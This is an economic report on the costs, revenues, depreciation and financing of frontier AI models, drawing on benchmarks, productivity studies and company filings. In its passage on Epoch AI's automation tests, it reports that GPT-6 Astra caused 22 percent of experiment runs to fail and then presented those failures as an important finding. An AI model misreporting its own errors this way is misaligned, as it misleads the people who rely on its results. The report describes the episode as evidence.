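Running the model also costs money each time, and the price of one attempt can be misleading because some attempts fail. Suppose an employer lets a model try a task, has a person check the result, and gives the task to a person if the model has failed. Let m be the cost of the attempt, h the cost of checking, q the chance that the work is acceptable, and H the cost of having a person do the whole task. The expected cost is

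m + h + (1 − q)H.

This is cheaper than using a person from the start only if m + h < qH.

The Remote Labor Index provides figures for most of these terms. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, according to the United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. A project counts as automated if human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety gave Anthropic's Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 per project and other models up to $50. In the table, the human cost avoided is the success rate times $632.60.

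| Model | Success rate | AI budget per project | Human cost avoided per attempt | Left to pay for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | −$50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | $3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 | −$10 |

An employer who sent every project to an AI first would save almost nothing or lose money. The budgets are upper limits, so the real costs were probably lower, but the employer would also have to pay someone to check the work. An hour of checking at the freelancers' average rate costs about $22. If Fable 5 used its full budget and each project took an hour to check, it would have to succeed on 27 percent of projects for the employer to break even.

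That may not be far away. The best success rate rose from 2.5 percent when the index first appeared to 15.8 percent less than a year later. Employers can also choose which projects to give to an AI. Paying up to $150 for work that would otherwise cost $633 is a very good deal if the employer knows in advance that the model can do it. A project's length is a poor guide to whether it can, because the models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Retrying a failed project may not help either, since a model that lacks a skill will probably fail each time.

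GDPval gives a much more favorable result. Its tasks take professionals seven hours on average, and Tawil reports that on a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or called it a tie 83 percent of the time. Suppose a professional costs $60 an hour, or $420 per task, and an AI attempt costs $10. The expected cost is about $141 with one hour of checking, $261 with three, and $381 with five, which leaves hardly any saving. When a model usually succeeds, checking time matters more than the price of the AI. As Tawil points out, an employer may still have to check all of the work of a model that is right 99 percent of the time.

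Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that the benchmarks' tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions. Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work. The October round used six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

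Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its employees, but that their work on every task would still have needed revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Correcting that takes someone who understands the experiment. But the researchers dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in a newer round of testing met the employee standard.

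How much work AI could take over depends heavily on the quality an employer requires. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) applied a relatively low standard, "minimally sufficient" quality, to text tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in mid-2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects that, if the trend continues, the rate will reach 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030. Minimal quality may be enough for an internal summary, but a client paying for an architect's drawings will want more.

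### Cheaper AI and more expensive frontier models

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance is falling fast. Epoch AI found that it has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a slower decline of fivefold to tenfold a year.

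If Epoch AI's rate also applied to freelance projects, an attempt that costs $150 today would cost about $12 in a year. Adding $22 for checking would bring the total to about $34, well below the $100 of human work that Fable 5 saves per attempt. Fable 5 would then stop losing money on these projects, even if its abilities didn't improve.

Falling prices make the revenue from automating knowledge work harder to estimate. Cheaper AI takes over more work, but each task brings in less revenue. If the price falls by a factor of ten and the amount of work rises only fivefold, total revenue halves. Employers can also wait a year and get the same ability for much less, which limits what they will pay for it now. Competition among developers determines how much of the fall in cost they have to pass on to customers.

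The most capable models have not become cheaper to use. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found that Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than Fable 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). Long tasks can cost much more. One run of a programming test took 19 days and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

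Kan and colleagues think many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, and they expect the benefits of AI to become more concentrated in a few fields. A $2,600 run costs four times as much as an average freelance project, but less than three hours of a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. If Kan and colleagues are right, the total wage bill overstates the market for the best models. Older, cheaper models would do most of the routine work, and a developer would have to recover the cost of each new frontier model from customers with unusually valuable problems.

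### What employers have gained so far

Programming offers the best evidence because software companies record their work in detail and adopted AI early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts).

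Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of that increase came from AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting it. To remove company-wide trends, they used coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. This is less certain than a result from a randomized experiment, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

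Spending on one of the company's two AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026. If the estimate of 1.46 is right, AI accounted for about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests, at roughly $60 each. Suppose a developer costs the company $15,000 a month and each additional pull request is worth as much as the others. The company then gets $6,900 of additional work for $856, or 12 percent of its value, close to the 10 percent in the worked example. Including the other tool and review time would raise the cost. The value of the additional code is also unknown, though the changes became larger on average and the share that developers later reversed did not rise.

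Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent as automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Older systems may be harder to integrate with AI, though the gap may also reflect the different technology they use.

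More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, saved 180 percent more batches of changes and worked on 50 percent more projects, but released only 30 percent more software. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

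The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which AI speeds up some steps and people still limit the others. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which code X and human review R matter equally, output Y is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and R both start at 1 and the amount of review stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent.

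The need for human review limits what employers will pay for AI that only writes code, but a model that also did the review could be much more valuable. The modest gains so far therefore don't show that better models would be worth little. Developers have a strong incentive to automate the remaining human steps, because each one limits the value of the work AI already does. But these findings come from software and exclude programs that companies build for their own use.

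The gain most relevant to the race among AI firms is the one employers get by switching to a newer model. A study by He and colleagues found no clear additional benefit for AI users after any of three major model releases, but few developers were still working without AI, so the comparison was weak. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains in their data followed the timing of major model launches.

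*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation organization METR, provides the most direct evidence. METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. A company whose researchers could work 1.8 times as fast with the newer model would have good reason to pay for it, but the study tested only one task, of a kind that suits AI well.

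Evidence for other occupations is less detailed. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common example, at 7.1 percent. The survey shows that AI has replaced some paid work, but it does not measure how much employers saved.

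### How much investment would be worthwhile?

GATE, an economic model published by Epoch AI researchers in 2025, supports the case for very large investment. It assumes that AI can do a growing share of all work as developers use more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Compute also limits how many AI workers can run at once. An imaginary planner who can foresee the results divides the economy's output among consumption, ordinary equipment, chips and research. Under standard assumptions, the planner invests trillions of dollars a year, far more than companies were spending.

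Labor earns more than $55 trillion a year, so being able to automate a large part of it even one year sooner is worth trillions of dollars. AI workers can also help produce more chips and more AI workers, which makes the economy grow faster. This conclusion depends on enough compute eventually automating nearly everything. If some steps still require humans, the return on additional AI falls quickly, as in the weak-link model.

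Even if GATE is right about how much investment is best for society, a private company may have reason to invest less, because it captures only part of the benefit that GATE's planner counts. In the worked example, reaching the same level of automation a year earlier is worth $1.9 trillion to society but $100 billion in gross profit to developers. Spending $500 billion to gain that year would be worthwhile for the planner, but developers would lose $400 billion if they paid for it themselves.

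The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known case for modest gains in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started with an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks in the American economy and assumed that employers would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saves about 27 percent of labor costs on such tasks, or about 14 percent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade.

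Acemoglu's numbers also imply a small market for AI. If AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost on 4.6 percent of tasks, American employers save about $125 billion a year on a wage bill of $10 trillion. They would not pay more than that for the AI, and three companies spending at Anthropic's current rate would pay about that much for compute alone.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in 2024 that Acemoglu's method was reasonable but his inputs were too low. Using other studies, they estimated productivity growth of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68, about ten times his. Acemoglu's figure for cost savings came from experiments with chatbots and early writing and programming tools. Models now work for hours or days without help and cost far less for the same performance, so both the share of tasks and the savings per task are probably higher than he assumed.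 The evidence from software still supports his broader point that large gains on individual tasks can produce much smaller gains in final output.

### When employers automate too much

People who lose their jobs buy less, and employers depend on their spending, so the wage bill is not the fixed pool of money this report has so far assumed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which this effect leads competing employers to automate more than is good for their combined profits.

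In the model, N identical employers each decide what fraction of their jobs to automate. A worker costs w and an AI costs c, so automating a job saves s = w − c. Each additional job is harder to automate than the last, at a rate given by k. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and a fraction η of the income that displaced workers lose is replaced by new jobs or benefits. Each automated job therefore reduces the industry's sales by

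ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

An employer keeps the whole saving s but loses only ℓ/N in sales, because its competitors bear the rest of the loss ℓ. It therefore automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. If the employers could decide together, they would count the whole loss and automate only (s − ℓ)/k.

Suppose a worker costs 100 and an AI costs 30, workers spend half their income in the industry, and 30 percent of lost income is replaced. Automating a job then saves its employer 70 and reduces the industry's sales by 35. With ten employers, each bears only 3.5 of that loss. Suppose also that the extra cost of introducing AI rises steadily from zero for the first job to k for the last. If k is 100, each employer automates 66.5 percent of its jobs, although 35 percent would be best for all of them. Compared with no automation, profit per job is only 1.2 higher at 66.5 percent, but would be 6.1 higher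 at 35 percent. An employer that held back alone would lose its own savings and still suffer from the layoffs at other companies.

The AI developers' customers are in the same kind of trap as the two developers in the race. The trap would benefit developers at first. If the 30 that an employer pays for each automated job goes to AI companies, their revenue averaged over all jobs is 20 per job under competition and 10.5 under restraint. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation to correct the problem. In this example, a tax of 31.5 per automated job would bring the automation rate back to 35 percent and cut AI revenue almost in half.

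The severity of the trap depends mostly on what happens to displaced workers. If they quickly found equally well-paid jobs, η would be 1, sales would not fall, and employers would not automate too much. The basic model also assumes that business owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this and several other assumptions and find that the problem remains, but they do not measure its size in a real economy.

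The long-run effect on developers could be the opposite of the initial one. The basic model holds each employer's output fixed, but a real company whose sales fell would produce less, so it would need less AI and fewer workers. Wages would also fall if many displaced workers were looking for jobs. An employer will not pay more for an AI than for a person who does the same work equally well, so lower wages would reduce what developers could charge.

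## Can a developer earn back the cost of a model before rivals catch up?

A trained AI model's revenue can collapse when a better model appears, because customers choose among the models on sale. This can happen even though the model doesn't wear out and its developer could in principle sell it for decades. Economists call an asset's loss of value with age depreciation. The faster models depreciate, the less time a developer has to recover what it spent, and if rivals catch up quickly enough, building the next one may not be profitable.

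### How fast customers leave

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this with sales data from the OpenRouter marketplace. They estimated each model's revenue by multiplying its weekly traffic by list prices, using traffic data from February 2024 to October 2026 that came mostly from archived web pages. They added capability scores based on tests by Artificial Analysis. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version is one fixed set of trained parameters, so an update that changes the parameters counts as a new version.

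The researchers followed each version's share of all paid revenue, starting four weeks after launch to skip the period when customers are still adopting it. From that point, the median frontier version lost half its share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year, it had about 4 percent of its starting share left.

Newer models from other developers accounted for about four fifths of a frontier version's decline. Its own developer's newer models accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers move between one company's models, and price changes explained almost none of it. This breakdown is less certain than the decline itself because it is based on 28 versions that were still on sale after a year and assumes that the appeal of some older models stayed constant. Raising the minimum age of those older models from six months to a year lowered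 the share attributed to rivals to 53 percent.

Anthropic's accounts are weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. But quarterly revenue grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, so about 72 percent of third-quarter revenue was new business, which would mostly have gone to recent models even if no existing customer had switched.

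### Losing 2.78 log points a year

Zhang and colleagues also derive the rate of decline from how customers choose. Let θ be the strength of customers' response to a difference in capability, s the version's own share of the market, and g the yearly improvement of competing models. A version whose rivals keep pace with the frontier loses share at the rate

θ × (1 − s) × g.

θ, which measures how strongly market share responds to capability, is estimated at 2.74, so a model one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise similar one gets about fifteen times its share. Frontier capability improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier version held 1.6 percent of the market. Multiplying θ by the yearly improvement and by the 98.4 percent of the market that the version did not hold gives a loss of 2.78 log points a year for a version that does not improve, which leaves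 it with about 6 percent of its original share after one year.

The formula's result is close to the loss the researchers measured directly, which was 2.56 log points, or a fall to about 8 percent of the starting level. They prefer an overall estimate of 3.2 log points, partly because the direct measurement omits versions that developers withdrew within the year.

How quickly a frontier model version loses share varies widely with what customers use it for. In programming, it loses half its share in nine weeks. In role-play, that takes about seven months, and in translation the researchers found no decline over the first year. Programming makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, so the overall rate is close to the rate for programming.

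All of these figures are shares of a fast-growing market. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after that year earned only 8 percent less in dollars than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the industry. If its revenue had grown only as fast as that of the largest developers, the fall in dollars would have been 67 to 78 percent.

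### A model that costs $3 billion

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on a model that initially earns gross profit at a rate of $6 billion a year. If that rate declines continuously by a constant d, the model's lifetime gross profit is $6 billion divided by d. At 2.78 log points a year, the model earns about $2.2 billion, leaving the developer with a loss of $0.8 billion. At half that rate of decline, it earns about $4.3 billion, leaving a profit of $1.3 billion. The developer breaks even at 2 log points a year, even though the rate of profit then falls by 86 percent every twelve months.

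This assumes that revenue falls as fast as market share, which is true only if the market doesn't grow. Zhang and colleagues calculated a typical frontier version's lifetime revenue, as a multiple of its early annualized revenue, for different rates of market growth. They used the measured path of market shares and discounted future revenue at 10 percent a year. The table applies their results to the $3 billion model.

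| Yearly growth of the market | Years of early revenue earned | Total gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $2.4 billion |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | $3.2 billion |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | $3.9 billion |
| 12.5-fold | 1.20 | $7.2 billion |

The model pays for itself if the market somewhat more than doubles each year. By the estimates Zhang and colleagues use, OpenAI's revenue has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about 4.5-fold, so recent growth has been enough. No market can grow that fast for long, and once growth slows, a model with the same early profit would have to cost less or keep its customers longer to break even.

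A developer can also reuse an obsolete model's data, training methods and research results in the next model, and several versions often share one expensive base. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by only 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or 39 to 50 percent. If $1 billion of the $3 billion went to methods the developer will reuse, the first model has to earn back only $2 billion, which it does even without market growth.

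Investors evidently value this reusable ability highly. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The models it was selling then could not justify that price if they were going to lose most of their market within a year.

### Cheaper competitors

When a developer releases a model's weights, any cloud company can sell access to the model, and competition among these companies pushes the price toward the cost of running it. A developer that keeps its model closed must then offer enough extra capability to justify charging more.

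Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every closed developer stopped improving its models while open-weight models kept advancing at the usual pace, each closed developer would still lose about 41 percent of its share in a year. The figure is rough because their category of outside alternatives also includes free versions and small models without test scores.

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on December 1, 2026, gives an idea of how far rivals trail the leading models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65 percent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, beat Ergo on two coding tests, so the gap is probably smaller than Ergo's results suggest.

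Whether a customer should pay ten times as much depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an attempt costs $10 with Opus 5.5 and $1 with Ergo. The extra $9 raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so Opus is the better buy if a failed attempt costs more than $45 to fix. That is 45 minutes of work for a professional who earns $60 an hour. Opus would easily be worth the extra money for a difficult change to a bank's software, but not for sorting routine email.

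Nobody knows how the market will divide between these two kinds of work. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) lists the share that "good enough" AI will capture as one of the main uncertainties about the industry.

Distillation can bring a competitor to a given level of capability sooner, because the competitor trains its model on the leader's answers instead of repeating all of the leader's research. If distillation raised the yearly improvement of competing models from 1.03 to 1.3 standard deviations, the rate of loss would rise from 2.78 to 3.5 log points a year. Without market growth, the $3 billion model would then return $1.7 billion instead of $2.2 billion.

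A competitor can't start copying the leader's model until it has access to it, so the leader stays ahead for at least as long as the competitor takes to collect the model's answers and train on them. The leader can extend that lead by restricting access to its best model, but then it loses sales.

Zhang and colleagues found that developers rarely change the price of a model already on sale. Yet the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71 percent a year, because new models offered more for the money and customers moved to them. A developer with an aging model therefore loses revenue mainly because customers leave, rather than because each customer spends less.

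Anthropic has also faced some direct pressure on prices. Cheaper new versions and negotiated discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 3.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, which is noticeable but far from a price war.

### Keeping customers

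An OpenRouter customer can switch models by changing one line of text, but Zhang and colleagues found that half of the adjustment to a new model still takes about five and a half weeks, since customers have to test it on their own work first. A large company that has negotiated a contract and checked a model against its own rules will probably take longer. ChatGPT users may move faster because OpenAI can switch them all to its new model on the day it comes out, but they stay with OpenAI.

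A developer earns much more from a model when customers switch more slowly. In the $3 billion example, halving the rate of decline adds more than $2 billion to the model's returns. But developers can't yet count on customers to stay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed obligations to its suppliers with its customers' freedom to leave at any time.

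Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect developers to solve this problem by selling applications instead of access to models. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic still earned most of its revenue in early 2026 from selling access to its models, but its programming tool, Claude Code, was growing very fast. Developers are also sending engineers to redesign customers' work, and they are beginning to sell AI agents as digital workers. An agent that works with every team in a company would learn a great deal that nobody has written down. Unless the company could transfer that knowledge to a competitor's agent, replacing the agent would be very disruptive.

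Such ties have helped business software companies keep gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that AI developers may find it hard to do the same, because Microsoft and other established companies already have the customers.

Applications that keep customers loyal could make AI development more profitable but less urgent. A developer with loyal customers earns more from each model, so the model is more likely to repay its cost. But the developer also loses less if it doesn't improve its models, and it gains fewer customers by pulling ahead of a rival whose customers are equally loyal. In the earlier example of two firms and one upgrade, neither firm upgraded when customers mostly stayed with their current firm.

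### Does a better model create value or just move it?

When a developer improves its model, its rivals lose profit as their customers leave, which economists call business stealing. Customers also get more benefit from the better model than they pay for. The developer has little reason to consider either effect when deciding whether to invest. Developers therefore invest more than is good for society if business stealing is larger than this unpaid benefit, and too little if it is smaller.

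Zhang and colleagues estimate that business stealing, the profit a developer takes from its rivals, is 0.74 times the benefit customers get without paying for it. Suppose an improvement earns its developer $1.5 billion, including $740 million taken from rivals' profits, and gives customers $1 billion of unpaid benefit. Society gains $1.76 billion, 17 percent more than the developer does. Developers will therefore turn down some improvements that would be worth making for society.

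The 0.74 comes from market shares. In the researchers' model of the market, three leading developers each have 27 percent and all other alternatives have 19 percent. A developer that improves its AI model draws customers from the other 73 percent. The two leading rivals hold 54 points of that and lose profit when customers leave, while the alternatives hold 19 points and are assumed by the researchers to earn no profit. Dividing 54 by 73 gives 0.74.

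This result conflicts with Raman and colleagues' account of leaderboard competition, in which one developer's gain is always another's loss and the group would be better off spending less. The two differ because Zhang and colleagues include the benefits to customers. A model quickly loses its value to its developer, but much of the improvement remains as better and cheaper AI for everyone else.

The estimate depends on assumptions about how customers respond to prices and how much profit developers make. Other plausible values give ratios from 0.15 to 0.89, all of which still imply too little investment. The main calculation also holds rivals' strategies fixed. In a simulation that let those strategies change, a cartel of developers released new versions less often than competing firms did, while a planner acting for society released them more often.

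But the planner counts only profits, customers' benefits and the cost of compute, leaving out accidents, misuse and lost jobs. The finding is good evidence that customers value what the race produces, but it is not evidence that a faster race would be safe.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2, 2026 gives the clearest view of a frontier developer's finances. The table draws on *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and the research firm Sacra. Some figures for the first two quarters are calculated from published totals and ratios.

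| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

*Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. The company returned to a loss in the third quarter, mainly because it spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and recorded $2.0 billion for a program that matches employees' donations.

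The donation charge involved no cash. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin also leaves out the shares Anthropic gives employees, which is more debatable because those shares are part of their pay, and existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

Gross margin is harder to establish because it should subtract only the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic's figure for compute and infrastructure also includes research. Even after all of that spending, 52 percent of revenue was left in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third. Before the prospectus became public, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44 percent. That estimate now looks low, unless Anthropic has large costs of serving customers besides compute.

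Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to whether it can earn back the cost of its models, because most of the loss was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was the adjustment, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, a form of debt that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed these investors, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss even though it paid no cash. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same nine months, according to Sacra.

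OpenAI's accounts are less complete because it has not published a prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a 2025 financial statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

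In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15 cents for each dollar of revenue.

Comparing Anthropic's revenue directly with OpenAI's is misleading because the two companies count sales through cloud companies differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, which keeps $20, and the developer has $60 of other costs. Using Anthropic's gross convention, the developer reports $100 of revenue and $80 of costs. Using OpenAI's net convention, it reports $80 of revenue and $60 of costs. The profit is $20 either way, but the profit margin is 20 percent under the gross convention and 25 percent under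 the net convention.

Accountants choose between the conventions by asking who controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that controls it is the principal and reports the full price, while one that only arranges the sale is an agent and reports its fee. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and large investors would examine this choice closely. The choice matters a good deal for Anthropic because nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

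### How profitable models can produce a loss-making company

A developer pays for its next model while it is still earning money from the current one. Suppose every model returns 1.5 times its cost, all in the following year, and each new model costs three times as much as the last.

| Year | Gross profit from the current model | Cost of the next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
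| 2 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 3 | $4.5 billion | $9 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| 4 | $13.5 billion | $27 billion | −$13.5 billion |

Every model earns a 50 percent return, yet the company loses more each year, and from year 2 onward its losses triple annually. It will keep losing money as long as each year's model costs more than 1.5 times as much as the previous year's. If it spent $27 billion again in year 5, it would collect $40.5 billion from its current model and make a $13.5 billion profit.

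A developer can thus argue that it loses money only because it is growing. That argument depends on a new model earning just as much if the developer stopped raising its spending. If rivals kept raising theirs, their models would soon be better, and the developer might not earn back even the $27 billion.

Outsiders can't easily check whether models pay for themselves, because no developer reports costs and revenue by model. Zhang and colleagues compared the revenue Anthropic and OpenAI each had left in 2025, after paying for the compute that served customers, with the value that each company's models and reusable know-how lost that year. The loss of value was greater at both companies, though not at OpenAI if the cost of serving its nonpaying users is excluded. At the much slower depreciation rates that official statistics use for software, the remaining revenue exceeded the loss at both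 companies.

The test was severe because its depreciation rates were at or above the high end of what the researchers had measured. Still, it suggests that neither company's models were clearly earning back their cost in 2025. Anthropic's position has improved a great deal since. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was 13 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was only 4.3 times as high.

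### Would imitation stop the race?

Narayanan and Kapur argue that imitation will eventually take away the reason to build frontier models. They base their case on the Bertrand paradox, economists' name for a ruinous price war between sellers of identical products. In their view, AI comes unusually close to the paradox's assumptions because the best models perform similarly, their developers have similar costs, and customers can switch easily. If prices fell to the cost of running the models, developers would have no money left to pay for training them.

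By their rough calculation, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion in five years at a net profit margin of 5 percent. The upper figure is about a quarter of world output. The calculation probably overstates the difficulty, because companies deduct the cost of their data centers, as depreciation, before they calculate net profit. An industry with a net margin of 5 percent has already recovered that part of its investment.

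The opposite view is that imitation forces leaders to keep releasing new models, because only the newest earn a premium. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87 percent of its market share in a year. Mowshowitz sees a milder case at Anthropic, whose revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 percent in the third. He attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular new versions of Claude at a time when OpenAI's Astra impressed customers. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip, so the slowdown is suggestive evidence at best.

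Both views can be right, depending on how long imitation takes. In the condition sV + L > C, faster imitation reduces sV, the new profit from a better model. It also threatens the profit from existing customers, so L, the loss from standing still, becomes a larger part of the reason to invest. But if equally good copies appeared immediately, a developer would have little profit to gain or lose, so sV and L would both be close to zero and nobody would pay for the next model to make money.

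Suppose the newest model earns $6 billion a year until a rival releases a good copy, and nothing afterward. If the model cost $3 billion, the developer needs a six-month lead to break even. If the next model costs $12 billion and the lead is still six months, it must earn $24 billion a year. Rising costs can therefore end a race even if rivals don't copy models any faster.

The accounts for 2026 support the second view so far. Anthropic made an adjusted profit two quarters in a row even though cheaper models were widely available, and discounts reduced its revenue only slightly. But OpenAI's losses show that having one of the best models doesn't guarantee a profit.

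Narayanan and Kapur would reply that this stage will last only as long as very expensive training keeps producing clearly better models. If progress slowed, competitors would be catching up with a leader whose models were barely improving. The leader's premium would shrink, and so would the penalty for skipping an upgrade. Developers might still profit from selling AI through their applications, but they would have much less reason to spend billions of dollars on a slightly better model.

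## Will investors and lenders keep paying for frontier development?

Even if a model eventually repays its cost, someone has to pay for it first. In 2026 the large technology companies paid for most of the data centers, and outside investors covered much of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent. Nearly all of them expected a return, so they had a reason to invest with or without a foreign rival. But most of the profits they hope for are years away, and investors can change their minds much faster than a developer can get out of its contracts.

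### Where the money came from in 2026

The largest source of funding was the ordinary business of the big technology companies. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the three companies planned to spend about $505 billion, while their operations had generated about $420 billion of cash in 2025. Some of the spending is unrelated to AI, and their cash flow is growing, but advertising and online shopping no longer bring in enough cash to cover all of it.

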